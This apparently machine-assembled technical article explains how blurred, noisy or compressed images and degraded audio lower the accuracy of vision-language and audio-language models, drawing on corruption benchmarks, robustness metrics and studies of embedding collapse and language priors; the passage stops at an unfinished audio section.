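# How blurred images and degraded audio affect multimodal models, and what adversarial training and self-supervised pretraining do about it

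## Noisy inputs, multimodal models and how robustness is measured

A multimodal model is a neural network that takes in text along with images, sound or both, and answers in text. Its inputs are often poor. Photographs are blurred, camera sensors add grain in dim light, messaging apps compress files, and microphones pick up traffic, other people's voices and the echo of the room. Researchers call such damage natural noise, or common corruption, when nobody designed it to fool the model. Robustness is how well a model's answers stay correct despite the damage.

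Researchers have studied two training methods as possible remedies. In adversarial training, a model learns from inputs that an algorithm has altered, within a fixed limit, to increase the model's error as much as possible. In self-supervised pretraining, it learns from data without human labels, for instance by predicting hidden parts of a picture or a recording. Judging either method requires understanding how an input reaches the model, what blur or background noise does to the signal, and what a robustness score measures.

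### From the input to the answer

A vision-language model answers questions about images, an audio-language model answers questions about recordings, and an omni-modal model handles text, images or video, and sound together. These models usually have three parts. For the visual case, *UltraViT* (2026) lists them as a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. The encoder turns the image into a list of vectors. The projector, typically a two-layer network, converts those into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words. The language model then writes the answer piece by piece, based on the image vectors, the question and the words already written.

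Suppose a user gives InternVL3.5-8B a photograph of a street sign, 448 pixels on each side, and asks what is written on it. Wang, Gao and colleagues built this open model at Shanghai AI Laboratory (*InternVL3.5*, 2025). Its encoder first cuts the picture into square patches that do not overlap. An image of H by W pixels gives N = HW/P² patches of side P (*Beyond Token Stacking*, 2026). InternVL3.5 uses a grid of 32 by 32 (*Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models*, 2026), so there are 1,024 patches, each 14 pixels wide. Transformer layers let the patches exchange information. The model then merges every 2 × 2 block of patch vectors into one, which leaves 256 vectors, each representing a square of 28 by 28 pixels. Larger pictures are split into several 448-pixel tiles, which the encoder processes separately (*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*,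 2026).

Wang and colleagues report 0.3 billion parameters for the encoder and 8.2 billion for the language model, so the encoder, which processes the blurred image first, has less than 4% of the total.

Models process sound in a similar way. Suppose someone plays a ten-second voice message to Qwen3-Omni, an omni-modal model from Alibaba's Qwen team. According to the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), the software first resamples the recording to 16,000 values per second, or 160,000 in all. It then computes a mel-spectrogram, a table of how much energy the sound has in each of 128 frequency bands, spaced roughly the way human hearing spaces pitch. Each column covers 25 milliseconds and a new one starts every 10 milliseconds, so the table has about 1,000 columns. The encoder reduces these to 125 vectors, one for every 80 milliseconds.

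The newer Qwen3.5-Omni shortens the audio sequence sixteenfold, to one vector per 160 milliseconds, according to the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026). Such compression can reduce accuracy in some designs. *Voxtral* (2025) describes Mistral's audio-language model, in which an encoder produces 50 vectors per second and an adapter reduces them to 12.5. When Mistral tried 6.25, the error rate on French speech rose by more than one percentage point, so it kept 12.5.

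In both cases the language model never receives the pixels or the waveform, so anything it can use about the sign has to be in those 256 vectors. If blur has removed the lettering, or the noise of a passing lorry has covered a consonant, the language model still produces a fluent answer, but it fills the gap using the wording of the question and what is usually true. This second source of answers is called the language prior, and it makes robustness considerably harder to measure.

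### Formulas for degraded images

The pixel in row i and column j has brightness x(i, j), on a scale from 0 to 1, before the image is degraded and y(i, j) afterward.

Blur is a convolution, which means that each new pixel is a weighted average of the old pixels around it:

y(i, j) = Σ k(u, v) · x(i − u, j − v), summed over all offsets u and v

The table of weights k is the kernel, and its entries add up to 1. A bell-shaped kernel produces Gaussian blur, a disc produces the blur of an out-of-focus lens, and a short line produces the blur of a moving camera. Averaging reduces differences between neighbouring pixels, so thin strokes and textures disappear first while large shapes remain. Benchmarks also classify zoom blur and glass blur as blur, though these fit the formula only loosely. Zoom blur averages progressively enlarged copies of the image, so the smearing increases towards the edges.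 Glass blur smooths the image and also swaps nearby pixels at random, which displaces detail.

Additive Gaussian noise gives every pixel its own random error:

y(i, j) = x(i, j) + n(i, j), with n drawn from a normal distribution of mean 0 and standard deviation σ

Values outside the range from 0 to 1 are clipped to the nearest limit. Shot noise, which comes from the random arrival of photons, follows a Poisson distribution instead, and its size depends on the pixel's brightness.

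Lossy compression throws information away by rounding. The JPEG format splits the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns with strengths c, and stores only

c′ = q · round(c / q)

where q is a step size. A lower quality setting means larger steps, and the faint, fine patterns round to zero. Resampling computes the picture afresh on a grid of another size. For a scale factor s, along one row,

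y(i) = Σ x(m) · h(i/s − m), summed over the old pixels m

where h is an interpolation function that gives most weight to the nearest old pixels. (When the picture shrinks, good software widens h to avoid false patterns.) Shrinking to a scale of 0.15 keeps 0.15², or about 2%, of the pixels, and enlarging the result afterwards brings none of them back.

Benchmarks define several severity levels for each formula by fixing its parameters. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026), a test suite for vision-language models, has low, mid and high settings, which are a radius of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 pixels for Gaussian blur, a σ of 0.02, 0.06 and 0.10 for Gaussian noise, and a quality of 80, 50 and 20 for JPEG.

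The same label can mean different severities for different corruptions, though. High shot noise in the same suite has a scale of 5. If that number is the Poisson rate at full brightness, as in the usual implementation, a mid-grey pixel gets a random error with a standard deviation of √(0.5/5), or about 0.32, three times that of high Gaussian noise. Some of the difference in results between two corruptions at "high" therefore comes from the choice of settings.

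### Formulas for degraded sound

For sound, let s(n) be the n-th sample of clean speech and w(n) that of a noise recording. Background noise adds to the speech:

y(n) = s(n) + g · w(n)

The gain g sets how loud the noise is. The standard way to state the result is the signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR, in decibels:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(speech power / noise power)

where power is the average of the squared samples, and the noise power includes the gain. At 0 dB the two are equally strong, and every 10 dB is a factor of ten. To build a noisy test clip, one picks the SNR and solves for g. Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024), in *Speech Robust Bench*, add recorded environmental noise at 40, 30, 20 and 10 dB, so their noise has between a ten-thousandth and a tenth of the power of the speech. That is fairly gentle. Talk in a crowded room can fall to 0 dB or below.

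Several sources at once make a useful example. Suppose K noises play together, each exactly as loud as the speech, and suppose they are unrelated, say a dog, rain, a keyboard and a stream. The products of one noise with another then average out to about zero over time, so their powers simply add, and the total noise power is K times the speech power:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(1/K) = −10 · log₁₀ K

If each noise source has the same power as the speech, the signal-to-noise ratio is 0 dB with one source, −3.0 dB with two, −4.8 dB with three and −6.0 dB with four. The second source lowers the ratio by 3 dB, and the fourth by only 1.2 dB. *RSA-Bench* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a test of audio-language models, mixes one to four noise recordings into speech. The paper describes a factor that matches each noise to the speech but then fixes that factor at 1, so the true ratios in its clips may differ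 from these.

Reverberation works differently, because the interference is the speech itself, arriving late:

y(n) = Σ h(m) · s(n − m), summed over all delays m

Here h is the room impulse response, which is what a microphone would record after a single sharp click. The formula is the one for blur in one dimension, except that each output sample depends only on current and earlier input samples. In a room whose echo lasts half a second, each syllable spreads over about six of Qwen3-Omni's 80-millisecond vectors. Speaking louder does not help, since the echo gets louder by the same amount, and an SNR computed from the background noise alone does not account for the echo. Real rooms usually have both echo and background noise, in which case the reverberant speech replaces s(n) in the first formula.

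### Natural noise and adversarial perturbations

None of these processes depends on the model that will receive the result. An adversarial perturbation does: it is a small change to the input that someone has computed, usually with access to the model's internals, to make that particular model fail as badly as possible. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, drew the line in terms of probability. For a classifier f, an image x and a set of corruptions C, they define corruption robustness as

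the average, over corruptions c from C, of the probability that f(c(x)) is the right label

whereas adversarial robustness takes the minimum over all perturbations within a small budget instead of the average over likely ones. The budget, written ε, is commonly a cap on the change to any single pixel.

The size of a perturbation is a poor guide to the harm it does. A typical adversarial budget of 4/255 lets each pixel move by at most 0.016 on the 0-to-1 scale. The mildest Gaussian noise in Saxena and colleagues' suite has a standard deviation of 0.02, so it moves many pixels further than that. The adversarial change is harmful because its small shifts all push the model's output in one direction, while random errors largely cancel.

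Natural noise can also be distributed as a fixed dataset for testing every model, whereas an attack has to be computed anew for each one. For this reason, Shah and colleagues left out the adversarial recordings when they released their noisy ones. (Perturbations made for one model do sometimes work on another.) Experiments are needed to determine whether protection against one kind of noise carries over to the other. A model that withstands average damage may still be vulnerable to a particular perturbation that an attacker can find, and a defence built for tiny worst-case changes may do little against a large blur that far exceeds its perturbation budget.

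### ImageNet-C and the corruption error

Most tests of natural noise follow the pattern of Hendrycks and Dietterich's ImageNet-C. They took the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and applied 15 corruptions: three kinds of noise, four of blur, four of weather and lighting, and four that they called digital, such as pixelation and JPEG compression. They applied each corruption at five severities, producing 75 damaged versions of the test set. They asked that nobody train on these corruptions, because they wanted to measure how well a model handles damage it was not trained on.

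Raw error rates mislead here, since fog hides more than a change of brightness does. So they divided by the errors of a reference model, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. With E(s, c) for a model's error rate on corruption c at severity s, the corruption error is

CE(c) = Σ E(s, c) / Σ E_AlexNet(s, c), each summed over the five severities

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values. A lower number is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by construction.

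ResNet-50, a much stronger network, scored 76.7%. On clean images its error rate was 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%, a ratio of 55%, so it lost a good part of its lead when images were corrupted. A model can have a better mCE simply because it makes fewer errors on clean images, so Hendrycks and Dietterich added a relative version that compares only the increase in error over clean images. On that measure, the ResNets did slightly worse than AlexNet.

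Robustness scores also depend on which corruptions a benchmark includes. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) points out that two corruptions overlap when networks that resist one also tend to resist the other. A benchmark with many overlapping corruptions counts the same ability several times, so its average score is a poor measure of robustness to other kinds of damage.

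### Accuracy drop, visual gain and relative corruption error

A vision-language model brings a difficulty that ImageNet classifiers did not have, because it can answer some questions without the picture. If a question is easy to guess from its text, blurring the image will hardly lower the score, and the model will look robust when it was barely using the image. Saxena and colleagues deal with this by running every test once more with the image removed. They define three quantities:

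- accuracy drop = clean accuracy − accuracy on degraded images
- visual gain = clean accuracy − accuracy with no image
- relative corruption error = accuracy drop / visual gain × 100%

Clean accuracy is the score on undamaged inputs, and both differences are in percentage points. At a relative corruption error of 100%, the damaged picture is worth no more than no picture. Higher values mean that it actively misleads. (This is not the relative measure from ImageNet-C, despite the similar name.)

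Results for InternVL3.5-8B show why the division is useful. Saxena and colleagues tested the model on MMBench, whose questions are mostly about what is visible in a picture, and on MMMU-Pro, which has harder, exam-like questions with ten options each. The worst of their 133 corrupted settings for the model was strong upsampling (enlargement by interpolation) on MMBench and strong zoom blur on MMMU-Pro.

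| | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 89.1% | 41.0% |
| Accuracy with no image | 38.3% | 26.8% |
| Visual gain | 50.8 points | 14.2 points |
| Worst accuracy drop | 31.7 points | 12.3 points |
| Relative corruption error | 62% | 87% |

Zoom blur lowered accuracy more on MMBench than on MMMU-Pro, but on MMMU-Pro it removed most of the benefit of having the images. Clean images raised the model's accuracy on MMMU-Pro by 14.2 points over having no images, and blur took away 12.3 of those points. The model answered 28.7% of the questions correctly with blurred images and 26.8% with none.

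The 87% figure is uncertain. Saxena and colleagues used 532 MMMU-Pro questions, and an accuracy near 41% on a sample of that size has a standard error of about two points. Dividing one uncertain difference by another, smaller one increases the uncertainty, and picking the worst of 133 settings favours those in which chance made the drop look larger. The ordering of the two benchmarks is probably right, but the exact percentages are less precise than they look.

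These scores all need a right answer, and an open-ended image caption has no single one. In *Benchmarking Large Multimodal Models against Common Corruptions*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2024) measured self-consistency instead, for example by how closely the caption of a damaged image matches the original image, or the caption the model gave for the original. As they acknowledge, a model that writes the same bad caption every time scores very well on the second measure.

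Transcribed speech does have a reference text, and there the usual score is the word error rate, or WER:

WER = (wrong words + missing words + inserted words) / words actually spoken

A lower word error rate (WER) is better. Shah and colleagues measure robustness as the WER on noisy speech minus the WER on clean speech, the counterpart of the accuracy drop. Unlike accuracy, WER can exceed 100%, because inserted words count as errors. If the speaker says three words and the model outputs nine unrelated ones, three words are wrong and six are inserted, so the WER is 300%. An empty transcript would score exactly 100%, so a transcript with a higher WER is worse, by this measure, than no transcript at all.

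## How blurred and degraded images change a model's answers

If the camera is slightly out of focus when it photographs the same street sign, the thin strokes of the letters fade while the post, the board and the sky stay roughly where they were. A 14-pixel patch that used to hold a sharp diagonal stroke now holds a grey smear, and the encoder turns it into a different vector. The vectors of blurred pictures also become more alike, whatever the pictures show. The language model then gets less information from the image and relies more on what is usually written on signs.

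Researchers have measured each of these steps, but mostly in different models, so the chain as a whole is an inference. The evidence is strongest for the damage to the input image and the resulting answers.

### Which kinds of damage cost the most

Saxena and colleagues ran VLM-RobustBench on eleven open models from four families, Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3, with 4 to 30 billion parameters. The 133 damaged versions of each test come from 42 kinds of damage at three severities, plus seven on-off changes such as flipping the picture. Their averages cover nine of the models, since they report two "thinking" versions of Qwen separately. For two of the families, the losses on MMBench, in percentage points, were:

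| | Qwen3-VL: low / mid / high | InternVL3.5: low / mid / high |
|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 2.3 / 13.1 / 28.7 | 3.8 / 17.6 / 30.6 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.8 / 6.0 / 25.3 | 0.8 / 7.9 / 26.3 |
| Zoom blur | 0.6 / 4.7 / 10.9 | 1.6 / 7.2 / 13.4 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 / 5.6 / 4.1 | 9.8 / 8.3 / 7.1 |
| Shot noise | 0.6 / 2.2 / 5.1 | 3.3 / 6.0 / 12.4 |
| Pixelation | 0.2 / 0.4 / 6.1 | 0.6 / 1.6 / 13.0 |
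| JPEG compression | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.6 |

Elastic distortion bends the picture as if it were printed on rubber. Molmo2-8B had the largest single loss, 33.9 points, under strong upsampling.

The kinds of damage that look worst to a person aren't always the ones that lower the models' scores most. JPEG compression at quality 20 leaves visible blocks, yet it lowers these models' scores by less than a point. Glass blur at its lowest setting is easy to overlook but lowers them by 8.1 points on average. Saxena and colleagues contrast this with darkening a picture to a tenth of its brightness, for which they report a drop of 1.6 points. That figure is uncertain because it is hard to reconcile with their appendix, which gives 4.0 points for the Qwen family alone. Even a 4.0-point drop is only about half the drop from the mildest glass blur.

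A possible reason lies in the encoder's first layer, which computes each patch's vector as a set of fixed weighted sums of the pixel values. If every pixel drops to a tenth of its value, all the sums shrink in proportion, and later normalisation steps scale them back up. (This holds only roughly, because real encoders subtract an average brightness first.) JPEG rounds away faint patterns but leaves strong edges where they were. Glass blur swaps pixels with near neighbours, which makes straight edges ragged and changes the proportions of the sums. Saxena and colleagues similarly propose that displaced pixels give patch vectors unlike those the model learned from, while darkening, noise and compression preserve the local layout. They did not measure the patch vectors, so this is still a hypothesis.

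The glass-blur results are also reversed, with the mildest setting doing the most harm. The settings may explain this. The only parameter listed is the width of the smoothing, which rises from 0.5 to 1.3 pixels. If the pixel swaps are the same at all three levels, more smoothing hides more of the raggedness they cause, and the "low" image is the roughest of the three. In that case, the reversal would come from the severity labels and be weak evidence about the models.

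The upsampling result needs more caution than it usually gets. Strong downsampling discards about 98% of the pixels and lowers Qwen's score by 4.9 points and InternVL's by 9.7. Sixfold enlargement by interpolation removes no information, yet it lowers their scores by 28.7 and 30.6 points. Saxena and colleagues attribute this to interpolation artefacts, but the artefacts would then have to be several times as harmful as losing nearly all the pixels. Their software may instead have cropped the enlarged picture back to its original frame, leaving one thirty-sixth of the scene, though they do not say whether it did. If it did, most of the 34-point drop comes from the missing parts of the picture, and the case that these models are "spatially fragile" rests on elastic distortion and glass blur instead.

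Turning the picture upside down lowers MMBench scores by 10.3 points, a larger drop than 39 of the 42 graded kinds of damage cause at their highest setting. Inverting the colours lowers scores by 10.1 points and mirroring by 6.9. Some of this reflects real difficulty, such as reading upside-down text. But the scoring kept the original answer key, so even a model that described the altered picture perfectly would lose points. Mirroring changes the right answer to a question about left and right, and inversion changes the right answer to a question about colour.

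### How much is chance, and does size help?

Because they ran each model 135 times, Saxena and colleagues used only a fifth of each benchmark, 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro. At low severity, a typical model got 1.8% of the MMBench questions wrong that it had answered correctly on undamaged images, and got 1.1% right that it had previously got wrong. From those rates, the standard error of one model's accuracy drop is about 0.6 points, and the same calculation gives 0.9 points for MMMU-Pro. An eight-point drop is far larger than these errors, but many of the finer comparisons rest on differences that are not.

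For example, they find that a higher severity did less harm than a lower one in 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. They argue that this cannot be sampling variance, because a fixed seed makes each degraded image identical from run to run. But a fixed seed doesn't remove the variance that comes from which 532 questions they drew. At low severity, where most drops are under a point, that variance alone will often reverse the order of two severity levels.

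Qwen3-VL-4B scored higher on MMMU-Pro with damaged pictures than with clean ones in 74% of the settings. The average gain was about half a point, or fewer than three questions out of 532. Every comparison used the same clean run, so a clean score that was slightly low by chance would produce the whole pattern. Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*, that accuracy can rise when picture quality falls. The effect may therefore exist, but the Qwen3-VL-4B result is weak evidence for it.

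Model size is a poor guide to robustness, and model family matters more. Qwen3-VL failed severely, losing more than a tenth of its clean accuracy, in 3.8% of settings at both 4 and 30 billion parameters. The rate was 9.8% for InternVL3.5-4B and 8.3% for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Strong shot noise lowered accuracy by over 12 points for Gemma and InternVL, and by between 5 and 6 points for Qwen and Molmo. Within each family, the larger models lost slightly less on MMBench, though each of those trends rests on two or three models.

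Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL with its weights rounded to 4 bits and the half-billion-parameter SmolVLM2, both small enough for phones and other devices. Moderate blur made each model fail on three of 100 pictures that both had got right. Three errors in a hundred are compatible with a true loss of anywhere from under 1% to about 8%, so the test could not have detected a modest difference between the models and is only weak support for the finding on size. Erol's separate finding, that rounding the weights adds three points of sensitivity to blur, also rests on three pictures.

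Tu and colleagues' comparison of 84 CLIP models is more informative, since many larger models use CLIP-style encoders for vision. According to Erol, they concluded that the encoder's architecture strongly affects sensitivity to blur, and that fine-tuning can weaken a helpful reliance on shape. An effect of architecture would fit the gaps between model families in VLM-RobustBench, although those families also differ in training data.

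### A second benchmark with a different ranking

*Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions* (Qiu, Kan and colleagues, 2025) presents MLLM-IC, a benchmark that covers 40 kinds of image damage and 34 abilities. On a subset with 8.4% of the questions, eleven models averaged 65.0% with clean images and 60.1% with damaged ones. Blur lowered scores the most, by 9.9 points, followed by compression at 8.8, texture changes such as sharpening at 8.3 and noise at 7.0. Colour changes lowered scores by 1.8 points and geometric changes by 1.1.

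In both MLLM-IC and VLM-RobustBench, some forms of blur are harmful and most colour changes are mild. Much of their apparent disagreement about geometric distortions comes from how they classify them. MLLM-IC uses "geometric" for a single transformation applied to the whole picture. It classes distortions that vary by region, such as elastic distortion, as "shape-changing", and these lower scores by 5.7 points. In VLM-RobustBench, simple rotation and shearing are also not among the most harmful distortions on MMBench.

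Differences in severity may explain part of the disagreement about compression. For corruptions whose scale has no natural limit, Qiu and colleagues (2025) set the top level at the point where people can still just recognise the picture, which is probably well beyond JPEG quality 20. Their models, which include LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 alongside GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are also older on the whole. The earlier *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models Across Distribution Shifts and Augmentations* (2024) ranked Gaussian noise as the most harmful change, but in VLM-RobustBench weak Gaussian noise has no measurable effect on MMBench. No ranking of corruptions has held across benchmarks so far, which is a reason to distrust any single one.

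MLLM-IC also shows that blur can lower strong models' scores a lot. GPT-4o fell from 70.5% to 53.6%, Gemini 2.0 Flash from 79.7% to 65.3%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 78.7% to 65.3%. MiniGPT-4, which apparently made little use of the pictures, scored 27.7% on clean images and 28.3% on damaged ones.

### Embeddings draw together

Between the pixels and the answer sits the encoder, and here the best measurements come from CLIP. CLIP turns each picture into a single vector of length 1, its embedding, and classifies the picture by finding the caption with the most similar vector. Bao, Deng and He (2025), in *Mint*, asked what damage does to the arrangement of these vectors. Write zᵢ for the embedding of picture i, z̄ for the average over all pictures, and z̄_c for the average over class c, with C classes in all. They define

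inter-class variance = (1/C) Σ ‖z̄_c − z̄‖², summed over the classes

intra-class variance = the average of ‖zᵢ − z̄_c‖² within each class, averaged over the classes

Classification is easy when a model's embeddings vary a lot between classes (inter-class variance) and little within each class (intra-class variance), so that each class forms a tight cluster far from the others. For all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, both variances shrank steadily as severity rose, which means the embeddings became more alike both within and between classes. Bao and colleagues call this embedding variance collapse. Across 76 versions of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 with inter-class variance and 0.86 with intra-class variance.

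They explain the collapse with a simplified model for two classes. Each embedding contains a class signal μ, a number d_irr of features unrelated to the class, a shift s·δ that the damage adds equally to every picture, and random noise in d_noise further features, where s is the severity. Scaling the result to length 1 gives

inter-class variance = ‖μ‖² / D

intra-class variance = (d_irr + s² · d_noise) / D

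where D = ‖μ‖² + d_irr + s² · ‖δ‖² + s² · d_noise

Suppose ‖μ‖² = 10, d_irr = 30, ‖δ‖² = 40 and d_noise = 10. With no damage, D is 40 and the two variances are 0.25 and 0.75. At s = 1, D rises to 90 and the variances fall to 0.11 and 0.44. The class signal is as strong as before, but because the length is fixed, whatever the damage adds makes the signal a smaller share of the total. The average similarity between two randomly chosen pictures rises from 0 to 0.44, since it equals 1 minus the sum of the two variances.

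The mathematical model suits fog better than blur, because fog adds a similar haze to every picture. Blur mainly removes detail, so it should also weaken μ, which the formula keeps fixed. Inter-class variance would then fall even faster. The correlation of 0.98 is limited evidence that the collapse causes errors, because anything that declines with severity will correlate with accuracy. Bao and colleagues provide better evidence. They adjusted CLIP's normalisation layers during use to push the class averages apart, using CLIP's own guesses as labels, and accuracy rose on several corruption benchmarks, as one would expect if the collapse causes errors.

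*Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) tests classifiers that first use CLIP to score a photograph on readable concepts and then name the class from those scores. On a set of bird photographs at severity 5, the paper describes the embeddings as largely preserved, with a cosine similarity of 0.73 between damaged and clean versions of a picture. Yet the top-scoring concept changed in 89 to 100% of pictures, and accuracy fell from 75–78% to 16–29%. A cosine of 0.73 is an angle of about 43 degrees, which may be larger than the angle between the embeddings of two similar species. If so, the two papers agree, because embeddings can stay in the same broad region while losing the small differences that separate classes.

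It is less certain how far this applies to vision-language models, because they process hundreds of patch vectors per image rather than one summary vector.

### What the language model does with a poor picture

A language model that receives poor vectors often answers anyway instead of reporting that the picture is unreadable. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) blurred the pictures of twelve benchmarks in seven steps, until no outline was recognisable, and counted the answers that never changed. The share was 29% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 32% for the 3B version and 48% for LLaVA-1.6. LLaVA also lost the least accuracy, 12.4 points against 28.4 for the larger Qwen, but this may be because it relies least on the pictures rather than because it is the most robust of the three.

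On RePOPE, which asks whether a given object is in the picture, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%, but the answers that never changed were still 93.3% correct. Zhou and colleagues take this to mean that models get credit for answers that ignore the missing detail. A simpler explanation could be that a model says "no" whenever it cannot see the object. Its original "no" answers would then all survive and stay as accurate as they were, while its "yes" answers would flip and become wrong. Since the answer to roughly half the questions is "no", overall accuracy would end up a little above 50%. Defaulting to "no" is arguably sensible, but other cases are harder to excuse. When asked what some cows were eating, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "hay" at every level of blur, though the correct answer was grain. As the picture faded, its explanation moved from what was visible to what cows generally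 eat.

Zhou and colleagues also found that the prior can determine the answer even when the picture is sharp. They used edited pictures, such as an ostrich with three legs, and trained small classifiers to read the leg count from the language model's intermediate layers. In half of the cases where Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the usual number, the classifiers could read the true number from an intermediate layer, but later layers overrode it. The prior would probably override the fainter evidence from a blurred picture more often, though they did not run this test on blurred pictures.

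The extent of this fallback depends on how degraded the picture is. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports how often Qwen3-8B mentions objects that are not in the picture when it writes a description. The rate was 6.8% with clean pictures, 6.8% and 7.6% at two levels of blur, and 76.6% with no picture. The share of real objects that it mentioned fell from 47.6% with clean pictures to 45.3% and 42.6% at the two levels of blur. Moderate blur therefore made the descriptions slightly less complete and hardly less truthful, and the model invented objects on a large scale only when it had no picture.

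Language priors also account for the small losses on reasoning tests. Averaged over Saxena and colleagues' nine models, having the picture raised scores by 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, so models had far less to lose on MMMU-Pro. High-severity damage removed 9.7% of that benefit on MMBench and 13.0% on MMMU-Pro, a measure called the relative corruption error. Reasoning does not seem to help a model work around a bad picture. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 35.2% on clean MMMU-Pro pictures when it answered directly, and its worst drop was 9.0 points. The "thinking" version scored 50.0%, and its worst drop was 23.1 points. Presumably it got more out of the pictures and so had more to lose, though only a score without pictures would confirm that.

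Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Visual Corruptions in LVLMs*, argue that language priors are only part of the explanation, because damage to shape and damage to texture lead to different mistakes. Their method corrects the model's answer using the difference between its output for a picture and its output for two altered copies, one reduced to edges and one cut up like a jigsaw. On pictures with two kinds of damage at once, this raised LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy from 45.5% to 57.3%. An older method of the same type, which compares the picture only with a noisy copy, reached 54.3%. Distinguishing shape from texture therefore seems to help, but the older method achieved about three quarters of the improvement without doing so.

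### Photographs from real users

Software produced all of this damage. Qiu and colleagues (2025) checked how realistic synthetic motion blur is by comparing it with real camera shake, using a standard measure of distance between sets of images, where lower means more alike. The distance from real blur was 15.9 for synthetic blur and 22.9 for sharp pictures. They call the synthetic blur faithful, though it is not closer to real blur than sharp pictures are by a wide margin.

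Real photographs also tend to have several faults at once, and their order matters. In tests by Qiu and colleagues (2026), LLaVA-1.5 scored 49.5% with noise followed by blur and 25.1% with blur followed by noise, assuming their labels list the steps in order. The formulas for the two combinations also suggest that blur followed by noise is worse. Blurring a noisy picture averages away much of the noise, but noise added after blurring is added to a picture that is already faint. Real cameras produce the worse order, because the lens blurs the light before the sensor adds noise.

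Blind people take many blurred or badly framed photographs because they cannot see the viewfinder. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave four models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.2 90B and Molmo 72B) pictures of household products from VizWiz, a collection of photographs by blind users, and asked them to name the product. GPT-4.1 did best. It was right for 98% of the pictures without faults, 75% of those with blur, rotation, bad framing or similar problems, and 69% of those with more than one fault. Sighted people could recognise some products that none of the models could.

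These losses are larger than most of the synthetic ones, and they come from a model that appears to be bigger than any in the first version of VLM-RobustBench, though OpenAI has not disclosed its size. They do not reflect image quality alone, because the flawed and flawless pictures show different products, and Garg and colleagues found that rounded cans and panels of nutritional text also lowered accuracy. Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2024) found a similar mix of causes in *Explaining CLIP's Performance Disparities on Data from Blind/Low Vision Users*. The 25 versions of CLIP they tested were 15 points less accurate on blind users' photographs than on pictures from the web, partly because of lighting and partly because CLIP did not recognize objects such as those that disabled people use.

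Of the 86 blind and low-vision people Garg and colleagues surveyed, 39 said they mostly or almost always rely on AI alone to read a medication label. In an earlier study they cite, only 46% of 265 VizWiz photographs of medicine packages were legible.

### Newer proprietary models

The conference version of VLM-RobustBench covers 15 models, including GPT-5.4-mini, and Saxena and colleagues report the same main losses of about 8 and up to 34 points. Other 2026 tests of proprietary models each cover one narrow task, and the results depend heavily on the task.

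In *Seeing vs. Counting* (Liu, 2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash copied out the structure of line drawings and read most of the small, clean ones exactly. Its remaining weakness was spatial and appeared even in undamaged images. On large grids, it missed 2.8% of the horizontal lines and 0.8% of the vertical ones. When it read the grid a second time, turned on its side and with close-ups of the disputed places, 86 of 96 readings were perfect, compared with 57 when it repeated the upright reading.

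*How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) also found a spatial weakness when it tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on scientific figures. Rotating a figure lowered the quality score of the models' descriptions by 19.4 points on average. Low contrast lowered it by 4 to 7 points, and noise had almost no effect. Blurring one element lowered the best models' scores by 8 to 10 points if nothing else in the figure revealed what it was, and by 1 to 3 points if they could reasonably infer it from context.

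Losses are much larger when the answer depends on fine detail. In *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026), which tests whether models can name a typeface, Gemini 3 Flash led with 66.7% on clean pictures and lost 17.3 points under blur, while Qwen3-VL-8B stayed between 46% and 53% throughout. The paper calls this a trade-off between capability and fragility, and warns that the best model on clean pictures may not be the most reliable one. But Gemini's score under blur, 49.4%, is still within Qwen's range, so blur removed its advantage without putting it behind. In *THEMIS* (2026), GPT-5 looked for copied regions in manipulated scientific images. Gaussian blur removes the fine texture that contains the traces of copying, and it cut GPT-5's success at locating these regions by more than 23%.

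## How background noise degrades audio models

Background noise damages the spectrogram that an audio encoder reads cell by cell, in each frequency band at each moment. Models typically work with the logarithm of the total power in a cell:

level of a cell = 10 · log₁₀(speech power + noise power)

Because the spectrogram uses a logarithmic scale, the louder sound largely determines the level in each cell. Noise 10 dB weaker than the speech raises the level by only 0.4 dB. If the noise is 10 dB stronger, the speech adds only 0.4 dB, so the cell looks almost the same whether or not anyone is speaking, an effect called masking.

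The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of an audio clip is an average, and the ratio can vary widely between cells of its spectrogram. Vowels carry most of the power of speech, mainly at low frequencies, while consonants such as f, s and t are quieter and higher in frequency. At an SNR of 10 dB, the vowels may be louder than the noise while many consonants are quieter than it, and a listener who hears only the vowels cannot tell "fifty" from "sixty".

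### Rain, typing and voices

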